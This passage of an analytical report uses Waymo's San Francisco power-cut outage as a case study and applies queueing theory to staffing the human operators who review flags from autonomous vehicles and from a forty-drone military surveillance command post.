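Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble.

Missy Cummings, who studied pairs of operators with 24 robots, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

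Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, when it had few cars. A rule requiring one brief check per car can be sensible for a small fleet but overwhelm the staff of a large one. Waymo said afterwards that it was adapting the checks to its current scale.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith offers three explanations, which he labels speculation. The power cut might have broken the wireless links, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account of a spike in requests and a backlog fits a shortage of capacity best, but it doesn't rule out bad queue management.

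### The missing figures

Outsiders cannot settle that question, because Waymo has not published how many requests arrived, how long they waited or how the system ordered them. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months after the power cut, and Waymo has not said how many agents could answer questions about dark traffic lights. It withheld request rates from Congress as confidential, and its representatives declined to say at the city hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

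If all 7,000 crossings had needed a ten-second check, the checks would have taken roughly 19 hours of work, or about 17 minutes for each of 70 agents. That is a light load over an afternoon and evening, so the requests must have been tightly bunched, or each took much longer than ten seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents could take them. At a minute per check, each agent would have had 100 minutes of extra work, enough to overload the team if most of it arrived within an hour. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since certifying more agents would do little to shorten each check.

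### Why sharing gave little protection

The power cut made many cars ask for help at once, so there were few separate peaks for a shared queue to even out.

The effect can be put in numbers. Suppose each of N vehicles raises a flag in a given minute with probability p, and any two vehicles have correlation r. The number of flags then has mean Np and variance

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

With forty drones and p = 0.2, the mean is 8 flags a minute. If the drones are independent (r = 0), the standard deviation is 32% of the mean for forty drones and 10% for four hundred. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is 70% for forty drones and 64% for four hundred, so increasing the fleet and its staff tenfold barely smooths the flow.

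Sharing between cities is more useful, because San Francisco's power cut did not affect the traffic lights in Phoenix. If Waymo's pool covers every city, as its letter suggests, agents who would otherwise have had little to do could have helped with the surge. But an ordinary request from a car in Phoenix might then have had to wait behind the requests from San Francisco.

### Working through a backlog

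Suppose ten operators share a queue and each referral takes 30 seconds, so they can clear 20 a minute. Normally 14 arrive each minute, which keeps the operators busy 70% of the time. Then a common cause raises arrivals to 40 a minute for five minutes. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores random variation.

- In five minutes, 200 referrals arrive and the team clears 100, so 100 are waiting at the end.
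- The last of these waits 100/20 = 5 minutes.
- Once arrivals return to 14 a minute, the team gains on the line by 6 a minute, so clearing it takes 100/6, or about 17 minutes.

A five-minute surge therefore disrupts the service for about 22 minutes. During that time, 433 referrals arrive and wait an average of two and a half minutes. More than half arrive after the surge has ended and are unrelated to its cause.

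Divided control would produce the same waits if the surge hit all vehicles equally, because no operator would be idle.

Recovery is slow because it depends on the small margin between capacity and normal arrivals. If 18 referrals arrived in a normal minute instead of 14, the same backlog would take 50 minutes to clear.

### How stopped cars create more work

The calculation leaves out the further trouble a waiting vehicle can cause. A car that waits at a junction blocks the cars behind it, some of which may belong to the same company. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday. Operators may need to free particular cars first in such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

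Even a little extra work can stop a queue from clearing. Suppose that, in the example above, each waiting vehicle leads to one more request every 19 minutes. By the end of the surge, about 114 requests are waiting, and they generate 6 new ones a minute. This equals the team's spare capacity, so the queue never shrinks, even though the original cause has gone. Smith's spiral could therefore happen in principle even if the company made no mistake in how it ordered its requests, but there is no evidence of how many extra requests the stopped cars caused.

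The stopped cars also made work for other people. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says the true number was higher because staff put their normal duties before paperwork. In seven of these incidents a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.

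Waiting can also make a small problem bigger. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*), because a remote agent can't recharge a battery.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests to remote staff. By the end of January, it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also reported a system for prioritizing operational problems.

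This remedy depends heavily on speed. If an alert brought arrivals back to normal after two minutes instead of five, only 40 referrals would be waiting in the example, and the line would clear in about seven minutes. But the checks existed for safety, so dropping them makes sense only if the cars cross dark junctions well enough on their own, which Waymo says they did in the vast majority of cases.

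Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described another approach in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. At the San Francisco hearing, one of the city's supervisors likewise wanted Waymo to be able to call on far more staff in an emergency.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules on 28 April 2026. From July, companies must answer emergency hotlines within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether several of their cars got stuck together. However, this reporting requirement covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive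 away. Companies don't have to report a car that waits ten minutes for an agent and then continues by itself, so the requirement wouldn't cover most stops like those of 20 December.

In August the Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). When a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, Waymo said it had reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Acting early probably limited the number of stranded cars, but the storm did not test the new blackout measures, because flooding is a different problem from failed traffic lights.

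### A decoy that confuses every drone

The closest military parallel would be a new type of decoy that every drone's classifier scores as ambiguous. All forty drones in the running example use the same software, so they would share the same weakness, just as Waymo's cars shared one rule about dark traffic lights. This analogy is not evidence of how a command post would perform.

If the decoys double each drone's rate of flags to one every two and a half minutes, the drones would raise 16 flags a minute, while the five operators can clear only ten. If a drone raises no new flag while it circles, the line would stop growing once about 15 drones were out of action, because the other 25 would together raise ten flags a minute. The screen would show only about ten waiting flags, which looks manageable, but more than a third of the drones would have stopped searching, compared with about six drones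 at a time in normal conditions.

Circling drones don't block each other as cars do, but they drain their batteries and leave ground unwatched. A commander also can't suspend the service during an attack. Sending one instruction to the whole fleet, which worked for the dark traffic lights, would be riskier with drones. An order to ignore anything resembling the new decoy would clear the queue, but the enemy could then disguise real launchers to look like it. The enemy also chooses when to reveal the decoys, and may do so just before an attack, when a backlog would do the most harm.

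## Staffing a command post for surges

### The square-root rule

A team needs at least as many operators as its offered load, R, plus a few more because referrals arrive at random. The square-root rule gives the margin:

operators = R + β√R.

If there were always a free operator, the number of referrals in progress would average R, with a standard deviation of √R. β is therefore the number of standard deviations of spare capacity that a commander chooses to keep. Halfin and Whitt proved the theorem behind the rule in 1981, and Technion's lecture notes *QED (QD, ED) Queues* include the proof. In large teams, the share of referrals that have to wait depends only on β. It is about half at β = 0.5, 22% at β = 1 and 2 to 3% at β = 2.

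Small teams do slightly worse under the rule. The running example has a load of 4, so at β = 1 the rule gives 4 + 2 = 6 operators, one more than the post has. By the Erlang C formula, 28% of flags would still have to wait. With 11 operators and a load of 8, 24% would have to wait.

A commander can choose β by weighing delay against staff. Let r be the cost of keeping one referral waiting for a minute, divided by the cost of one operator for a minute. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman found that the β that minimizes total cost is close to √(r/(1 + 0.25r)) when r is below 10, and close to √(2 ln(r/2.5)) above that. β = 1 suits a post where a minute of waiting costs about 1.3 times as much as a minute of an operator's time. If waiting costs a hundred times as much as staff, because the flag may show a launcher, β rises to 2.7 and the running example needs ten operators. Nobody can estimate the cost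 of a launcher's escape that precisely, but the number of operators isn't very sensitive to r, and the post would still need ten at r = 200.

The number of consoles also limits a team, because a reserve operator can't help without a free one. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) uses the rule to set the numbers of nurses and beds in a hospital together, because a patient may have to wait for either.

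The margin covers only ordinary variation around a known load. In a surge the load itself rises, so the commander has to apply the rule to the higher load. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (thesis, 2017) examines how to adapt the rule when demand is more volatile than planners expected.

### Three posts and their surges

Suppose three command posts each have a load of 8 in normal hours and 24 in a surge. At β = 1, a post that staffs for its own surge needs 24 + √24, or 29 operators, so the three need 87. If they share one team and only one post surges at a time, the load is 24 + 8 + 8 = 40, and 47 operators are enough.

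| Arrangement | Peak load | Operators needed | Busy time in normal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 24 each | 87 | 28% |
| Shared team, one post surges | 40 | 47 | 51% |
| Shared team, two posts surge | 56 | 64 | 38% |
| Shared team, all three surge | 72 | 81 | 30% |

In the best case, sharing a queue reduces the staff needed by 40 people. Evening out random arrivals, the gain that queueing theory predicts for a shared queue, accounts for only six of them. The other 34 depend on the posts not surging at the same time.

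If each of the three posts spends 10% of its time in a surge and the surges are independent, two or more coincide 2.8% of the time, and a team of 47 is large enough for the other 97.2%. But if one offensive causes surges at all three posts at once, as one power cut stopped cars all over San Francisco, the team is too small 10% of the time. If each case takes 30 seconds, the queue would grow by 50 flags a minute during those surges.

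The extra handling time from coordination also matters far more when surges coincide. If all three posts surge together and handling takes 9% longer in the shared team, the team needs about 87 people, which cancels the staff saving. If only one post surges, handling would have to take almost twice as long to cancel it. Before three posts merge their operators, logs of their past surges are therefore more useful than another estimate of how much sharing slows people down.

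Because large teams cope well with high utilisation, managers may also leave them too little spare capacity. In one of the Technion examples, 101 agents handle a load of 100. They are busy 99% of the time, 88% of callers wait, and if one agent leaves, the queue grows without limit.

### How busy operators should be

Saephan and Sadler take their limits of 40% and 70% busy time from older research. The 40% limit comes from a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain on supervising autonomous vehicles. For the 70% limit, they cite a 1980 book by Rouse and a 1978 report by Schmidt on the workload of air traffic controllers.

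Saephan and Sadler's own data come from a simulator experiment in September 2022. Twelve licensed pilots, averaging about 5,000 flight hours, each managed four or twelve air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco and radioed controllers for clearances. Saephan and Sadler timed 1,117 exchanges and kept 1,075 that followed the standard pattern. They used the measured call lengths for four and twelve aircraft to estimate those for five to eleven, then simulated a single pilot for 1,000 half-hour periods with each number of aircraft.

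| Aircraft per pilot | Busy time | Average wait for a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s |

With six to ten aircraft, the pilot stays within the two limits. The waits are less reliable than the busy times, because Saephan and Sadler calculated them from the single-operator formula instead of recording them in the simulated queue. The formula assumes that call lengths vary widely, but all simulated calls for a given number of aircraft had the same length. Accounting for equal call lengths would alone halve the calculated waits.

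The busy times are probably too low, because the simulated pilot switches calls instantly. If switching took three seconds, the most aircraft a pilot could manage while staying below 70% busy time would fall from ten to eight. Real pilots also had problems that busy time doesn't measure. Those with twelve aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale, and wrong call signs or frequencies were common even with four.

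The 70% limit means that large teams need more operators. At β = 1, operators exceed the limit once the load passes about 5.4, even though few referrals wait long. A post with a higher load therefore has to set its team size by dividing the load by 0.7 instead. The three separate teams together grow from 87 operators to 105, and the shared team for a single surge grows from 47 to 58.

The lower limit is a problem in normal hours, when those 105 operators would be busy only 23% of the time and the 58 would be busy 41%. A fixed team can stay within both limits only if its heaviest load is no more than 1.75 times its lightest. A post whose load triples therefore has to bring in extra operators when the load rises and send them away when it falls.

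It is unclear how strictly the upper limit applies to a ten-minute surge. Saephan and Sadler suggest that the longest stretch without a break may matter too. A commander could reasonably accept 85% for a few minutes if the operators can rest afterwards, but should not plan a whole shift at that level.

### When flags arrive together

The square-root rule assumes that referrals arrive one by one. Daw and colleagues worked out how many people a support centre for driverless cars needs when each request arrives as a batch of tasks. They based the estimate on the mileage of New York taxis and the rate at which Cruise's test cars needed human help in San Francisco, and assumed that each task takes a minute. They wanted all the staff to be busy at once no more than 0.1% of the time.

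On those figures, a fleet of a thousand taxis needs help only about twice an hour. With batches of 500 tasks, about 16 people would be working on average, yet the centre would need hundreds to meet its target. Daw and colleagues still count this as efficient, because at that fleet size it takes no more people than putting a safety driver in every car.

The number of staff needed doubles when batches double in size, but less than doubles when the number of requests doubles. For example, drivers in Los Angeles cover about twice as many miles as those in Minneapolis, and in the model, Los Angeles needs 1.8 times as many operators. A planner who treats a batch as just more arrivals will always provide too few people.

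For batches of n tasks, their approximation implies a larger margin:

operators = R + β√(R(n + 1)/2).

If flags in the running example came in threes, because three drones usually film the same convoy, the post would need seven operators at β = 1 instead of six. If flags came in batches of nine, it would need nine operators. Daw and colleagues offer the approximation as a guide to intuition, and it is least accurate when batches are rare.

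The published version of *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) applies the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, a different subject from the earlier version's. It found that the agency had gained a good deal by hiring more tracers than national guidelines recommended, and might have gained more by changing when its data system released new cases. A command post should check whether its own software also creates batches. For example, a classifier that processes video in five-minute blocks may raise all its flags at once, even when the events it flagged were spread across the five minutes.

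### Where extra capacity can come from

The three posts need the fewest people for a single surge if they share one large queue, but every operator must then be able to handle flags from 120 drones or more. It also becomes harder to judge which flags to handle first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposes software that scores each robot by how much an operator's attention would improve its progress, and sends operators to the robots with the highest scores. The scores stay valid when operators join or leave, which is useful in a surge. In simulations, the method came close to the best possible allocation. It assumes that all operators are identical and that the software knows each robot's likelihood of failure, which an enemy can change overnight.

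Small regional groups with overflow keep most of the benefit of sharing a queue and more of the local knowledge, unless jamming or an attack makes the whole region busy at once.

In the three-post example, a floating reserve requires only four more operators than the fully shared team, and most flags stay with operators who know the area. Each post keeps the 11 operators it needs for a normal load, and 18 more go to whichever post surges, bringing it to 29. The total is 51. NASA's panel of pilots and controllers considered standby pilots a poor use of people, so the reserve needs other work that it can drop at once, such as tidying the map or reviewing old detections. The usual danger is that this work gradually becomes essential and the reserve can no longer leave it during a surge.

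Staff from other desks cost almost nothing beyond training until the commander calls them. But an offensive that produces a surge of flags also keeps the fire-support and intelligence desks busy. The commander can therefore count on them when a new decoy or a software fault causes the surge, but much less during an offensive.

Remote reinforcement avoids that problem if the helpers sit far from the fighting. They need a secure link, however, and the surge may itself be the result of jamming that also disrupts the link. The post also has to confirm who the helpers are and what they are authorized to decide, and it should do this before the battle.

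The software can also send fewer referrals. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several AI agents that share one human. An agent can search existing records for a missing fact before it asks, keep searching while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Their rule for coordinating these choices cut total costs by 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that a successful search always gives the right answer, an assumption that is safer when processing purchase orders than when identifying decoys.

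Withdrawing flags is the most useful part for the command post. If another drone gets a clear view of the vehicle by the wood, the software can remove drone 17's flag from the queue. Merging several flags on one object is also fairly safe. Ignoring a whole class of objects is dangerous, and checking a sample of the suppressed flags gives little protection. Suppose the software suppresses four flags a minute and sends one in ten of them to an operator. If one in twenty suppressed flags is really a launcher, the operators will see the first one after about 50 minutes on average.

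The options also differ in who decides and how soon a helper is useful. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume that helpers have used the software before and that the post has set up their accounts and consoles.

| Option | Who decides a referral | Time until a newcomer is useful |
|---|---|---|
| One large shared queue | The operator who opens it | None, if everyone already works from the queue |
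| Regional groups with overflow | The region's operator, until someone outside accepts it | Under a minute per case, to read its record |
| Floating reserve | The reserve operator, after accepting it | One or two minutes, if he or she heard the shift briefing |
| Staff from other desks | The newcomer for routine cases, a regular operator for the rest | About ten minutes, longer without recent practice |
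| Remote reinforcement | The remote operator, within limits set in advance | Ten to thirty minutes, including identity checks |
| Fewer referrals at source | The commander who approved the rule | None |

Helpers who need a briefing can make a short surge worse. If an operator stops for five minutes to brief a newcomer, the team handles ten fewer flags. A newcomer who takes 45 seconds per flag then needs another seven and a half minutes to make up for them. In a surge shorter than about twelve minutes, the team does better without the help. This is a strong argument for giving the reserve the same briefing as everyone else at the start of the shift.

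### Authority, shifts and rest

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out an approach that gives subordinates room to decide within their commander's intent. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for the result. A shared queue fits that principle if the commander states beforehand which decisions any operator may take. For example, any operator could be allowed to label an object a probable decoy and ask for another look. A classification that would lead directly to an attack might need a named person on each shift.

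During a surge, the person with the authority to approve referrals may become the bottleneck. If one referral in five needs the shift leader's approval and each approval takes 20 seconds, the leader can keep up with 15 referrals a minute. Above that rate, approvals fall behind even if the post adds operators. The shift leader needs a deputy with the same authority, or a narrower list of cases that need approval.

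The Army's current manual on command and control covers four components: people, processes, the network and command posts (the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*). Adding operators during a surge depends on all four. A sixth operator adds no capacity to a team of five unless they have a place to sit, a connection, a login and a rule about which flags to take.

Standard advice to US infantry company commanders is to cross-train command post staff, make and enforce a rest plan, and ensure that their deputies know about critical decisions that may arise while they are away. In a surge, posts often drop the rest plan first. The plan also affects how many people a post needs, since six consoles in constant use take 12 people in twelve-hour shifts or 18 in eight-hour shifts, before allowing for leave and casualties.

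Some peaks are predictable, such as those at dawn or before a planned attack. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) reviewed methods for services whose demand follows a daily pattern, and found that ordinary queueing formulas need little adjustment when cases are short. At 30 seconds per case, a planner can apply the square-root rule to each half-hour. Shifts can overlap at the expected peak so that two crews are present. However, the outgoing crew will be tired, and the shift briefing has to take place before the peak.

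### A plan for forty drones

Suppose the commander in the running example wants to prepare for a surge that doubles the flags from the normal 8 a minute to 16 for twenty minutes.

For normal hours, the plan adds a sixth operator, which cuts the share of time operators are busy from 80% to 67%. The six work in two groups of three, and each group covers twenty drones. Without overflow between the groups, flags would wait 13 seconds on average, and 6% would wait more than a minute. A single queue of six would cut the average wait to 4 seconds and the share of waits over a minute to under 1%, but each operator would have to follow twice as many drones. To get some of the benefit of a single queue, the software offers a flag to the other group after it has waited 15 seconds. Up to about a quarter of flags would wait that long.

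Two reserve operators work in the same room on tasks that can wait, and two people from other desks practise on the system every week. A shift leader who takes no flags decides when to call them. The post therefore has nine people of its own on each shift and ten consoles for operators.

The surge trigger should be the number of flags arriving, because the line may look short while many drones circle. A suitable threshold is 36 flags in three minutes, when the normal number is 24. If the software checks every three minutes, random variation will cause a false alarm about once every four hours. If the rate doubles, the software will raise an alarm within the first three minutes about 97% of the time.

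When that happens, the shift leader calls the four helpers. The software starts merging flags on the same object and holding back flags on ordinary trucks. The leader can release the held flags later. The calculation assumes that these software changes remove a quarter of the flags and that both the changes and the helpers are in place after five minutes. It also assumes that helpers take 45 seconds per flag and that drones fly on after raising a flag.

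- During the first five minutes, 16 flags a minute arrive and six operators clear 12, so 20 are waiting at the end.
- From then on, 12 flags a minute reach the operators. The ten of them can clear about 17, so the line disappears in roughly four minutes.
- For the rest of the surge they are busy about 69% of the time.

With the helpers but no reduction at source, the line would take 15 minutes to clear. With the reduction but no helpers, it would not shrink until the surge ended, because six operators can clear exactly 12 flags a minute. If the post did neither, 80 flags would be waiting after 20 minutes, and the line would take another 20 minutes to clear.

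If the drones circle until someone answers, the damage is mostly to the search rather than the queue. With six operators and no other measures, about ten of the forty drones would be out of action, compared with about six under the plan.

The plan can handle a doubling of flags, but a tripling to 24 a minute would exceed its capacity even after the software removed a quarter of them. The shift leader would then need a list, agreed in advance, of areas the drones can stop searching. The post should not choose these areas during the surge, since an enemy may have caused the surge to draw attention away from one of them.

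### What to measure

A ratio of drones to operators would not be enough to check the plan. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA-sponsored group's work on flights with several aircraft, says the right ratio also depends on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role (Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026)). A subgroup is developing simulations that can run a scenario thousands of times to show when people would need to intervene. A command post could do something similar with its own records if they contain the right times.

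The software should record when each flag arrived, was opened and was settled, and who handled the drone's previous flag. The post can then directly compare handling times for familiar and unfamiliar drones. If the times vary as much as the standard model assumes, the post needs about 1,600 flags under each arrangement to detect a 10% difference reliably. That takes a little over three hours at the normal rate. The same crew should work under both arrangements, because differences between operators could easily exceed 10%.

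The plan is sensitive to handling time. If handling a flag takes 33 seconds instead of 30, the average wait in a group of three without overflow rises from 13 seconds to 22, and the share of flags that wait more than a minute doubles to 13%.

To check whether flags come in batches, the analyst counts the flags in each minute of a steady period and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. A result near 1 means that flags arrive independently, and the square-root rule applies unchanged. A result near 3 means that they behave as if they came in threes, and the post needs a seventh operator. Neighbouring posts should also compare their logs, because a shared reserve is only worth having if their surges rarely coincide.

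These figures don't measure whether the decisions were right. Someone who did not handle the flags should review a sample from normal hours and a sample from each surge, including flags that the software merged or held back. If errors rise when operators are more than 70% busy, the 70% limit applies to this post. If they don't, the commander may be able to do without one of the helpers.

The helpers need a separate test. In an unannounced drill, the shift leader can feed recorded flags into the queue at twice the normal rate and time how long each helper takes to sit down, log in and close the first ten cases correctly. The plan allows five minutes to sit down and log in, and 45 seconds for each case. If the two people from other desks regularly need 15 minutes to arrive, they will miss most of a 20-minute surge, and the post should add them to the reserve or plan without them.
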